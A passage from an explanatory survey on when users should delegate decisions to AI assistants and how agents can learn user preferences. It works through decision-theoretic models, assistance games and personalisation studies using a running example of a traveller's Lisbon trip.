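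Adding one more bet is enough to make her refuse to delegate. Suppose x is 0.9, but the bet is void unless the agent's forecast is 60 per cent. If she decided for herself, she would accept without hearing the forecast, since she wins 0.1 half the time and otherwise nothing happens, but the agent always declines. Its beliefs and values haven't changed, but there is now a decision in which its disagreement with her makes her worse off.

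Dorst and colleagues point out that a person can trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain without trusting her about whether to throw out last week's bananas. They call this local deference, and it covers only decisions whose outcomes depend on the question on which the person defers. In an example from *Local Trust*, a forecaster says 75 per cent and the listener, knowing that she tends to be overconfident, settles on 70. The listener would still rather let her decide than decide without her forecast, but does best by combining the forecast with their own knowledge.

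An agent's better information can't always make up for its different values, even in a single decision. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) considers a choice between two actions when the principal knows the agent's preferences but not everything the agent has observed. The principal in the paper designs a prediction algorithm and the agent is a human official, but the mathematics is the same for a user and her software. Delegation makes the principal better off only if the agent's information could lead it to choose either action and the principal would agree with the choice in both cases.

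Suppose the Friday panel in Lisbon is worth 1 to the traveller if she meets useful people there, −1 if she doesn't, and 0 if she declines. She would accept at any chance above 50 per cent, but her agent gives more weight to her free time and accepts only above 70. Both put the chance at 75 per cent, so the agent would accept, which is worth 0.5 to her on average. Then it reads the list of participants, which moves its estimate to 60 or 90 per cent with equal probability. It declines at 60, where she would have accepted, and her average falls to 0.4. A more revealing list might move the estimate to 30 or 90, with 90 three times as likely. She would agree with the agent's decision in both cases, and her average would rise to 0.6. Learning a little more can therefore make an agent serve its user worse, even when learning a lot more would make it serve her better.

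### How reach changes the problems

So far the user and the agent have faced the same decisions, but an agent that can do more also faces different ones. An agent that answers a user's email has to reply when her manager asks why she is staying in Lisbon until Saturday, while an agent that only picks flights never gets that question. Herrmann and colleagues therefore use two probability distributions, one for the decisions the user would face on her own and one for those the agent would face on her behalf.

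To compare the two, they restrict each problem to accepting or refusing a gamble, where refusing always yields zero. The loss, L, is the average size of the mistakes, which include both the bad gambles accepted and the good ones refused. The gain, G, is the average amount won on good gambles accepted. The net score is

S = L − G,

and lower is better. The user should delegate if the agent's score on its problems is no higher than hers on her own.

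In one example, the user and the agent have the same beliefs and values, and both open any box whose expected payoff isn't negative. The user can reach only the first three of the five boxes, while the agent can reach all of them. The user is equally likely to come across any of her three boxes, and the agent any of the five.

| Box | Equally likely payoffs | Opened? | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
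| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | Yes | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | Yes | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | No | 1.67 | 0 |
| 4 (agent only) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | 0 | 2.50 |
| 5 (agent only) | 5, 5, 5 | Yes | 0 | 5.00 |

The user's score, her average loss minus her average gain, is 2.56 − 2.67 = −0.11. The agent's is 1.53 − 3.10 = −1.57, so she should delegate. She would still be better off if the agent charged her a fee smaller than the margin by which it does better. Herrmann and colleagues add that even an agent trying to minimise her payoff would be worth using if its worst option were better than her best. The agent's reach can also hurt her when its new options include much worse ones.

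A refused gamble that would have paid off adds to L and also leaves the user without the winnings, so the score equals missed winnings minus expected payoff. Suppose she would get a sure 2 on her own, for a score of −2. Half of the agent's problems are a sure 6, which it accepts. The other half are an even chance of 6 or −10, which it rightly refuses. The agent earns her 3 on average but misses 1.5, so its score is −1.5, higher than her −2, and under the rule she shouldn't delegate. A user who cares only about what she ends up with should compare expected payoffs instead. In the example with the boxes these are 0.67 and 1.90, so the conclusion there stands.

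### Which stage needs near-complete agreement

At stage one, the traveller needs to trust the agent only about flights, because the set of available acts is far from rich and no act in it depends on the agent's views about the rest of her life.

Stage two has far more options, but that doesn't necessarily make the set of acts rich, because the choices still mostly concern money, comfort and risk. The agent will sometimes put her at the top of a hill, but she can accept this if its trips are better on the whole than those she would find in the time she is willing to spend.

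Stage three comes close to what the theorem assumes. The agent can now act conditionally, for example by accepting the panel if the job interview moves to Monday and declining otherwise, which is the kind of combination that richness describes. It can also face decisions that nobody thought of when she gave it access. To let it settle whichever of these came up, she would need to agree with nearly all of its rankings, including how it compares a candid reply with a useful evasion.

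A user can gain from handing every decision to an agent and still do better by keeping some for herself. Suppose the agent handles forty errands a month, each two points better than she would have, and writes one letter to her manager that has a one in ten chance of losing her 500 points. If she hands over everything, she gains 80 points on the errands and loses an average of 50 on the letter, for a net gain of 30. She would gain the full 80 by handing over the errands and writing the letter herself.

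This works only if she can separate the errands from the letter. A dinner reservation is an errand, but a manager who can see her calendar can also learn from it that she is in Lisbon on Saturday. At stage one, the agent's decisions are easy to separate from the rest of her life. At stage three, many acts that look like one kind of decision are also another, and trusting the agent's taste in restaurants gives her little basis for trusting it with those.

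### What the results assume

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both the user and the agent maximise expected utility, and they acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice. A neural network, for example, may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They defend the assumption as a benchmark and argue that if broad delegation is this hard with a rational agent whose reasoning is visible, it must be harder with an opaque one. That seems right about how confident a user can be, but it is less clear what follows when the user herself doesn't maximise expected utility. A cautious user might refuse an agent that does better on average. A user who can't compare a candid answer with a safe job has no strict preference between them for the agent to violate, which may make the condition easier to satisfy.

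Richness matters more, because without it a single disagreement between agent and user need not make delegating a mistake, and no real assistant can perform every conceivable combination of acts. The theorem also shows only that delegating would be a mistake for some decision, not how likely that decision is or how bad the mistake would be. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability has the same limitation. The theorem is a good reason not to give an agent unlimited authority, but it is little help in deciding how much authority is too much.

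The most demanding assumption is probably that the user has sensible beliefs about the agent. In the rain example, she knows exactly how to interpret each forecast, but few people could give probabilities for what their assistant believes and values. A user who wrongly thinks her assistant is reliable will correctly calculate from that belief that she should delegate, and will then regret it.

The user could learn from experience whether to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues outline a version of this in which she repeatedly makes that choice, sees the result and gradually favours whichever option has gone better. In preliminary simulations with their box examples, a standard learning rule settled on the better choice, provided that the payoffs didn't vary too much. Trial and error suits booking flights, but they note that it is less useful as the stakes rise. A long run of good bookings also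 wouldn't show the user how the agent will write to her manager.

### When the agent's bias is known

Economists have studied a similar choice for decades, usually with a manager as principal and an employee as agent. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002), the manager can either delegate a decision to a better-informed employee or ask for advice and decide herself. She should delegate unless their conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

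In the bet on rain, hearing the forecast was never worse than delegating. Dessein's result differs because his employee shades his advice to get the decision he wants. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) explains that the manager loses far more from distorted advice than from letting a slightly biased employee choose. If a software agent reports honestly what it has found, that argument for delegation no longer applies, and the user's main reason to delegate is to save time.

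Herrmann and colleagues object that such models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. Dessein's main result does assume this, although Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that the same article also considers an uncertain bias. When the bias is uncertain, either delegating or asking for advice can be better. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) finds that a decision maker who is unsure of an expert's bias may do better to keep control and ask for advice.

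Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's model also allows for partial delegation. A worker knows which of four situations has arisen, and the manager doesn't. In three of them both prefer the same project, A, B or C. In the fourth the manager prefers A and the worker prefers C, with B as a compromise. Let q be the probability that their interests agree. With the payoffs in the experiment, the manager should let the worker choose freely if q is above 0.70, allow only A or B if q is between about 0.52 and 0.70, and insist on A if q is lower. At 0.6, for example, the manager's expected payoff is 60 from free choice, 70 from allowing A or B, and 64 from insisting on A. People playing the manager in the laboratory imposed tighter restrictions as q fell. But they often asked for advice and made the decision themselves rather than delegating, and the workers mostly told the truth except when interests conflicted.

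Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, consider which of many decisions a principal should hand over. Their parameter α is the share of her best possible payoff, B, that she can expect if the agent gets its own favourite option. She knows α in advance. If she finds out what the options are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e, then giving up the final say costs her

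E × e × (1 − α) × B

on average. It costs her nothing when only one of them is informed, because the other then goes along with that one's choice. Suppose α is 0.9 and the agent is always informed. For a flight where B is £100 and she would look into it half the time, she loses £5. For a reply to her manager where B is £5,000 and she knows the situation nine times in ten, she loses £450, although the agent agrees with her just as closely.

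In Aghion and Tirole's model, giving up control makes an employee work harder to find good projects, because nobody can overrule the employee's choice. A software agent's diligence probably doesn't depend on whether it can be overruled. Their distinction between formal and real authority applies more directly to software agents. A principal with too much to supervise keeps the right to decide but approves whatever the agent proposes, so in practice the agent decides. The same happens when a user approves payments by reflex. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal is right to approve, because they assume that the agent's favourite option always leaves her better off than doing nothing. That assumption would fail for a friendly reply that tells the user's manager about the interview.

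## Learning a user's preferences from few questions and choices

An agent could leave the interview out of its reply if it inferred that the traveller wanted to keep the interview secret, but it has little evidence about her preferences. She has made twenty trips, and after a few questions about the next one, she would rather book it herself. Most methods for learning from so little evidence start with a prior over her possible utility functions and a model of how a person with given preferences chooses. They use Bayes' rule to update the prior after each choice or answer.

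### One update, step by step

Suppose only two flights are left, a cheap one at dawn and an expensive one at midday. If the user cares mostly about price, the cheap flight is worth 10 to her and the expensive one 2. If she cares mostly about rest, the cheap flight is worth 0 and the expensive one 8. The agent starts 60 per cent confident that she cares mostly about price.

It then finds that on her last trip she had the same choice and took the cheap flight. This is good evidence that she cares about price, but people sometimes choose against their own preferences. A common model allows for this by making better options more likely without making them certain:

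P(a | u) = e^(β × u(a)) / Σ e^(β × u(b)), summed over all the options b.

Here u(a) is the utility of option a, and β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost never makes a mistake. With β = 0.25, someone who cares about price takes the cheap flight 88 per cent of the time, and someone who cares about rest takes it 12 per cent.

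To apply Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of her choice under it. This gives 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.528 for price and 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.048 for rest. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.92 that she cares about price. If she had taken the more expensive flight, that probability would have fallen to 0.17.

The result depends heavily on β, which the agent also has to guess. If β is 0.1, the cheap booking raises the probability only to 0.77.

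### When a question is worth asking

Now suppose the agent has no record of her last trip, so its probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.4. It can book a flight immediately or ask her first. Asking takes some of her time and attention, which counts as a loss of 1.

| What the agent does | Value if she cares about price | Value if she cares about rest | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the cheap flight | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
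| Books the dear flight | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Finds out, then books the better one | 10 | 8 | 9.2 |

Acting at once yields 6 and knowing her preference first yields 9.2, so the value of the information is 3.2. That outweighs the burden of the question, so the agent should ask. If it were already 95 per cent confident that she cares about price, acting at once would yield 9.5 and knowing first would yield 9.9. The gain of 0.4 wouldn't justify interrupting her.

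The wrong flight is worth 8 less to her than the right one under either hypothesis, so the agent should ask whenever its best guess has more than a one in eight chance of being wrong. The single cheap booking in her history would have made the question unnecessary. But the decision also depends on the stakes. If the flights' values were all ten times as large, the agent should ask even when it is 95 per cent confident.

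If she misunderstands the question one time in five, the gain from asking at 0.6 falls from 3.2 to 1.6. If she can easily change the booking, the agent may do better by acting first. Suppose correcting a mistake also subtracts 1 from the value she gets. Booking the cheap flight and letting her correct it yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8 on average, compared with 8.2 for asking, because she has to correct the agent only 40 per cent of the time. This assumes that she notices the mistake before the fare becomes non-refundable.

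An agent that considers one question at a time can miss useful combinations. Suppose a safe hotel is worth 6 to a user. A cheap hotel up a hill, with no refunds, is worth 10 to her if her knee has healed and her plans are firm, and 0 otherwise. The agent gives each condition an independent 50 per cent chance. Asking only about her knee is useless, because even if it has healed, the cheap hotel is worth only 5 on average and the agent still books the safe one. The same is true of asking only about her plans. Asking about both raises the average value from 6 to 7. If each question subtracts 0.4 from that value, the agent should ask about her knee first and about her plans only if the knee has healed, which leaves an average of 6.4.

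In 2002, Craig Boutilier formulated preference elicitation as a problem of planning a sequence of questions. The user's utility function is a hidden state, each question is an action with a penalty, and the agent updates its probabilities after each answer. The agent looks for the best strategy for the whole conversation, including when to stop asking and decide. This strategy is much harder to compute than the best next question, because the agent must plan for every series of answers the user might give.

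### Choosing without a reliable prior

An agent that doesn't trust its prior can choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much less the chosen option is worth to the user than the best one available. Suppose there is a third flight, worth 6 if she cares about price and 5 if she cares about rest.

| Flight | Regret if she cares about price | Regret if she cares about rest | Worst case |
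|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Dear | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The agent books the third flight whatever probabilities it assigns. At 0.6, she loses little, since the third flight has an expected value of 5.6 and the cheap one 6. At 0.95, the gap is more than 3.5 points, which is a lot to give up for protection against a preference she probably doesn't have. Minimising regret therefore suits a new user better than one the agent has served for years. The agent can use the same rule to choose questions, asking whichever would most reduce the worst-case regret and stopping when the remaining regret is too small to matter.

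### Learning from what the user does

Inverse reinforcement learning extends this kind of inference from single choices to longer sequences of behaviour. It looks for the reward that would explain the behaviour.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in having a robot watch a person, infer her reward and act on it. First, if she wants coffee, a robot that adopts her reward as its own will want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the reward she receives. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes she acts as efficiently as she can, but acting efficiently is often a poor way to teach. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies.

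They therefore model assistance as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which only the person knows. The person and the robot can see each other's actions. The person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because teaching and learning both increase their shared reward. Researchers now call these assistance games.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making one of each gives a higher total whenever θ is between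 41/92 and 51/92, but a person who ignored the robot would do so only if θ were exactly a half. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to make some choices to inform the agent.

In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones. They also varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be, which β sets in the flight example. Intermediate values worked best. A robot learns nothing from behaviour it assumes is random, and if it assumes the behaviour is perfect, it can't distinguish between the many rewards that would make the same path the best one.

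Teaching also requires the learner to interpret the lesson correctly. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a Berkeley dissertation, shows that when a person uses her actions purely as signals, she and the machine can do arbitrarily badly if it interprets them differently from how she meant them. For example, if a traveller rejects a hotel to show that she dislikes hills, her agent may conclude that she objects to the price and stop offering hotels in that range.

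Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in principle, the agent can act optimally without keeping the user's whole history, using only the current state of the world and its probabilities for θ. Computing the best behaviour is still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor and removes the assumption that the person is rational.

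### More goals than an agent could list

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. The space has 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Both players gain a point for every correct change and lose one for every incorrect change.

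The assistant uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, rather than considering the possible houses one by one. A search program then uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with a standard reinforcement learning method that had to learn to predict and act at the same time. Early in training, most of the blocks this method placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

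A simulated person working alone took about 200 building actions and completed 71 per cent of the house. The standard method's assistant hardly changed these numbers. With AssistanceZero, the person took 158 actions and the pair completed 80 per cent, with the assistant building 27 per cent of the house.

The assistant also needed a realistic model of people. Simulated builders that maximised the reward worked faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Builders that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but worked too slowly. Training with a combination of the two produced the best assistants. Real people needed significantly fewer actions with the resulting assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert.

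The assistant could give some help while knowing very little about the goal. Every house needs a foundation, so it could start digging as soon as the person had marked the outline. It needed specific information to add the decorations. It also learned from corrections: when it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. A personal assistant could similarly look up flights before it knows which one the user wants, and leave choices that depend on her tastes until later.

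The experiment was easier than assisting a traveller in two ways. The person in it had a complete plan in front of her, while the traveller has none for her week in Lisbon. Every mistake in the experiment also carried the same one-point penalty, but one wrong sentence to the traveller's manager could outweigh a hundred good bookings.

### Questions and rules in ordinary language

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the calculation from the flight example to ordinary conversation. Its program, REVOIR, uses a language model to write several guesses about what the user means and score how well each fits what she has said. The model then simulates her answers to possible questions and estimates how much better the agent would do with each answer. The agent asks a question only if the expected improvement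 outweighs the burden on the user.

Many other programs ask whichever question would reduce their uncertainty most. This can waste the user's time. For example, learning whether she likes window seats reduces uncertainty but doesn't help the agent choose between two flights that both have them. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that two such programs gave answers about as good as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

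REVOIR was also tested on simulated cooking tasks, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied about 50 per cent of them, roughly the same as a program that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. When REVOIR could also read examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 per cent for new users. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this setting satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

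REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct an answer afterwards, as the flight example would suggest. Ordinary reasoning models did not weigh the options this way. With more reasoning effort, they generally asked for clarification less often, apparently because they used the effort to improve an answer to what they had assumed the user meant.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it would miss the value of asking about both the traveller's knee and her plans. Its users were also simulated by language models, which may be more patient and consistent than people.

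An agent that serves the same person repeatedly shouldn't have to relearn their preferences each time. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a program that turns a short conversation into a list of written rules. CLIPR compares possible responses to some example requests and asks the user about differences they haven't yet expressed a view on. It then writes the rules and applies them to later requests. If its accuracy drops unexpectedly, it may ask again, but it adopts a revised rule only if the revision does at least as well on the decisions it has already checked.

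Hyk and Saisubramanian tested this on three sets of household tasks with invented user profiles. The table shows how often the agent picked the option the user preferred, averaged over four language models.

| Tasks | No information about the user | Transcript of a conversation with her | CLIPR's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 50% | 64% | 83% |
| Tidying a house | 28% | 34% | 48% |
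| Fetching objects | 31% | 60% | 67% |

CLIPR needed up to 96 per cent fewer calls to a language model than a method that learned from continual feedback. In a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, it asked up to five questions at the start. It then chose correctly 84 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of request, compared with 70 per cent for the transcript method. On unfamiliar kinds, CLIPR chose correctly 87 per cent of the time and the transcript method 85 per cent.

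Nearly all the participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately. But information can be lost when a preference is turned into a rule. In one published excerpt, a user says to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and the program writes a rule to avoid it after lunch. For someone who eats at noon, that rule would start about two hours too early. Because the rules are in plain language, the user can at least read them and correct the mistake.

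### Telling preferences from mistakes

All these methods assume some connection between what a user wants and what she does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't establish that connection. In its model, which resembles Critch and Krueger's, a planner p turns the person's reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all her biases and errors. The agent observes only π, and for every possible reward function there is some planner that produces π.

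A traveller who always takes the midday flight may even hate it and reliably choose the opposite of what she wants. If the agent assumes nothing about how rational she is, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would give it at least half the maximum possible regret. Observing more bookings can't solve this, because the result holds even if the agent can predict what she will do in every situation.

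Choosing the simplest explanation of a user's behaviour is not enough to identify her preferences. If a planner p with a reward R explains what she does, then so does an anti-planner −p, which makes the worst choices for whatever reward it has, with the reversed reward −R. The second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first. Some absurd explanations, such as that she values only doing exactly what she does, are even simpler than the truth, because a realistic account has to include every bias she has and how strong it is.

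Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They don't think this makes the task hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's preferences, so they must share such assumptions. A language model has probably picked up many of them from human writing. Asking the user directly also helps if the agent assumes that she usually means what she says. But that is still an assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the order of the questions can change people's judgments of their own values.

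The formula with β is one such assumption. It treats mistakes as random, so an agent using it misreads people who repeat the same mistake. Suppose the traveller cares about price but books late at night and clicks on the first flight listed, which is always expensive. After three such bookings, an agent with the original prior and β = 0.25 will be 99.6 per cent confident that she cares about rest. It will then calculate the value of asking her as only 0.03, so it won't ask the question that would have corrected it.

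### Users who are still finding out what they like

A user may also choose badly because she hasn't tried the alternatives. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a bandit problem, in which a person repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown. In each round she suggests an option, the agent picks that one or another, and she receives the reward. The agent sees her suggestions but never the rewards.

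If a user already knows what she likes, the agent can pick whatever she has suggested most often. If she is still learning, this rule may prevent her from ever finding the best option. For example, she might try a hotel, find it acceptable and suggest it again. The agent then treats this as a preference and keeps booking it, so neither of them discovers that the hotel next door is better.

Chan and colleagues prove that a better strategy exists if the option the user suggests most often is the one that has worked best so far. The agent keeps trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise follows her most frequent suggestion. In the long run, the pair almost always choose the best option. When the agent could choose between acting and watching, it learned to try options for her first, then observe her choices, and finally act on what it had learned.

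They also ran simulations with four options and 50 rounds. The table shows how much the agent's help changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person learns | Agent models her learning correctly | Agent assumes she already knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far, sometimes at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
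| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising options she has tried less, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |

A person who switches options after every failure learns poorly on her own, because she abandons good options after one bad experience. But she is the easiest to help, because her suggestions show the agent exactly how the last round went. Similarly, a traveller who complains at once about a bad hotel is probably easier to serve than one who is too polite to mention it.

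These were standard learning rules rather than real people, and an agent that modelled the wrong rule often did harm. Exploration can also inconvenience the user in ways the averages don't show, since she has to sleep in the hotels the agent tries out. An agent could begin with small experiments that are easy to undo, or describe an unfamiliar option and let her decide.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

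A description of a product helps only if it covers what the user needs to know. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that people often can't answer a question about what they want because they haven't formed a preference yet. They divide a product's features into three types. People can state a preference about search features, such as price, when asked. They need to see examples to judge experience features, and they need an explanation to judge credence features, such as the difference between two fabrics.

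In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. After seeing examples, they could state a preference in 85 per cent of cases, and after an explanation in 75 per cent. A feature's type often varied from person to person, so an agent can't decide in advance which features to explain.

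A question the user can't answer takes up her time without helping the agent. If the traveller doesn't know whether she wants a flexible fare, her answer may be close to random, and so worth almost nothing. An explanation that adds a burden of 2 but lets her answer reliably is still worth giving when the information is worth 3.2.

Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated users, each with a target clothing item, film or book. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94 per cent of the time when it had all the user's preferences at the start. When users had to form their preferences during a conversation of up to five turns, they chose the target only 28 per cent of the time. The best result for any model in any category was 56 per cent. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but they rarely explained anything. One fifth of GPT-5.2's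 questions asked users to confirm something they had already said.

When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions of the examples with complete ones from the catalogue, the share of users who chose the target rose from 36 to 46 per cent. All five models have successors, which may do better.

The simulation simplifies how users form preferences. Each simulated user has a correct item from the start and becomes aware of her reasons for wanting it. A real user may have no such target. She might come to prefer a quiet hotel or a central one depending on which her agent describes first, and the agent can't settle which is right by looking for a preference she already had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' requirement that a good assistant shouldn't steer its user is hardest to meet here, because any explanation leaves something out.

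### Preferences that change

*ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on preferences that emerge or change during a task. The user withholds some preferences until the agent asks, and is flexible about others. Some preferences can't be met, so the user has to accept an alternative. Others arise from information the agent brings up. For example, a user may realise she needs checked luggage only when she sees a fare that includes it.

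The benchmark has 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios, with simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, had the following average scores, where 1 means full satisfaction.

| Type of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it fails to satisfy them. No model satisfied every preference in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Telling the models to consider their uncertainty before each step made no consistent difference. A triggered preference is hard to find this way because the user has nothing to report until the agent mentions the relevant feature.

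*ACCORD* covers changes within one task, but a personal assistant may serve someone for years. An agent using Bayes' rule can allow for gradual change by lowering its confidence over time. Suppose it is 92 per cent confident that the traveller cares about price, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year that her priorities reverse. After a year without new evidence, its confidence is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.08, or about 84 per cent. This is below the 87.5 per cent threshold, so a question that wasn't worth asking last year is now worth asking.

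Agents that store fixed rules have more difficulty when preferences change. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume stable preferences, and CLIPR's check on new rules could work against a user who has changed her mind, since a rule that is right for her now may do badly on her earlier decisions. An agent that also reads her mail could look for reasons to expect a change. A message saying that she has finished physiotherapy is a better reason to ask again about hotels on hills than another year passing.

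## Predicting a user from other people's data and personal records

A message about physiotherapy is useful only to an agent that already reads the traveller's mail and knows about her knee. An agent she installed this morning has no such records. But its developer may have data on thousands of other people. If their preferences resemble hers, the agent only has to learn how she differs from them.

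### A few dimensions that everyone shares

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people's preferences vary along a small number of shared dimensions. The value of an option to a user is then

r = w · f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

Here f is a list of features that score the option the same way for everybody, and w is the list of weights one user gives those features. The agent can learn f from other people's choices, so it needs the user's own choices only to learn w.

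Suppose hotels vary in cheapness and quiet, each scored from 0 to 1, and every user's two weights add up to 1.

| Hotel | Cheapness | Quiet | Value at weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Value at weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above a bar | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| On a back street | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

If the traveller prefers the hotel above the bar, the weight she gives to a low price must be more than 0.5. The agent can then offer a pair of hotels that tests whether the weight is more than 0.75. Each answer halves the range, so five answers narrow it to a width of about 0.03, provided she answers consistently. With that estimate, the agent can rank every hotel in Lisbon, including those it never asked her about.

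Shenfeld and colleagues apply this to the replies that a language model writes. They start with a grid that has a row for each person and a column for each pair of replies, and records which reply the person preferred. A standard method for summarising a large grid by a few patterns gives a first guess at the weights and features. They then train a neural network to compute the features of any reply, and adjust the weights and features together until these predict the recorded choices well. For a new user, the program keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. It asks the user about the pairs for which its predictions are least certain, and 15 such questions were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

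In a test with simulated users, each with two preferences, such as for short or formal replies, the tailored replies beat the original ones 83 per cent of the time after ten answers. A separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to do as well. In a test with real people, each of 28 volunteers compared 15 pairs of replies, then judged 15 more pairs, each containing a reply from GPT-4o and a version tailored to the volunteer. They preferred the tailored version 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 57 to 77. But the volunteers did not compare it with a version tailored to somebody else, so some of the gain may come from changes that most people would like.

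### The average person and this person

An agent can please many users without knowing anything about them individually. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical question on which 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. A model trained on everybody's choices can give the more popular answer, which disappoints 49 per cent of users. A model that correctly identified each user's group could satisfy all of them.

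Barreto and colleagues independently developed the same kind of factorised model. They tested it on simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length, giving 8,192 possible users. After ten examples of a new user's choices, the model predicted the user's other choices correctly about 70 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both now several generations old, did no better than chance with the same ten examples in their prompts. Another model learned its features from choices that weren't labelled by person. Adjusting its weights to the new user didn't help, apparently because pooling the data had already averaged out the differences between people.

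The developer also needs data from enough different people. Barreto and colleagues derive an upper limit on the model's error. Collecting more choices from the same people lowers this limit only so far, but it falls towards zero as the number of people grows. A developer who studied 20 business travellers thoroughly could still know little about a traveller with a bad knee.

Personal weights help much less with real users than with simulated ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user by a probability distribution instead of a single set of weights, and this distribution narrows as evidence accumulates. For new simulated users with very diverse preferences, the model predicted 95.1 per cent of choices, compared with 90.5 per cent for a single model for everybody.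 For new users in PRISM, a collection of real people's judgments of language models, the figures were 61.6 and 60.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. People in PRISM took part in fewer than six conversations on average, so their records may contain too little to learn from. They may also choose inconsistently or have fairly similar tastes, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

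Personal weights can even make predictions worse. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Shenfeld's method predicted 94.4 per cent of choices for simulated users in its training data but only 81.1 per cent for new ones, well below the shared model's accuracy. A few answers can easily suggest weights far from the user's true ones.

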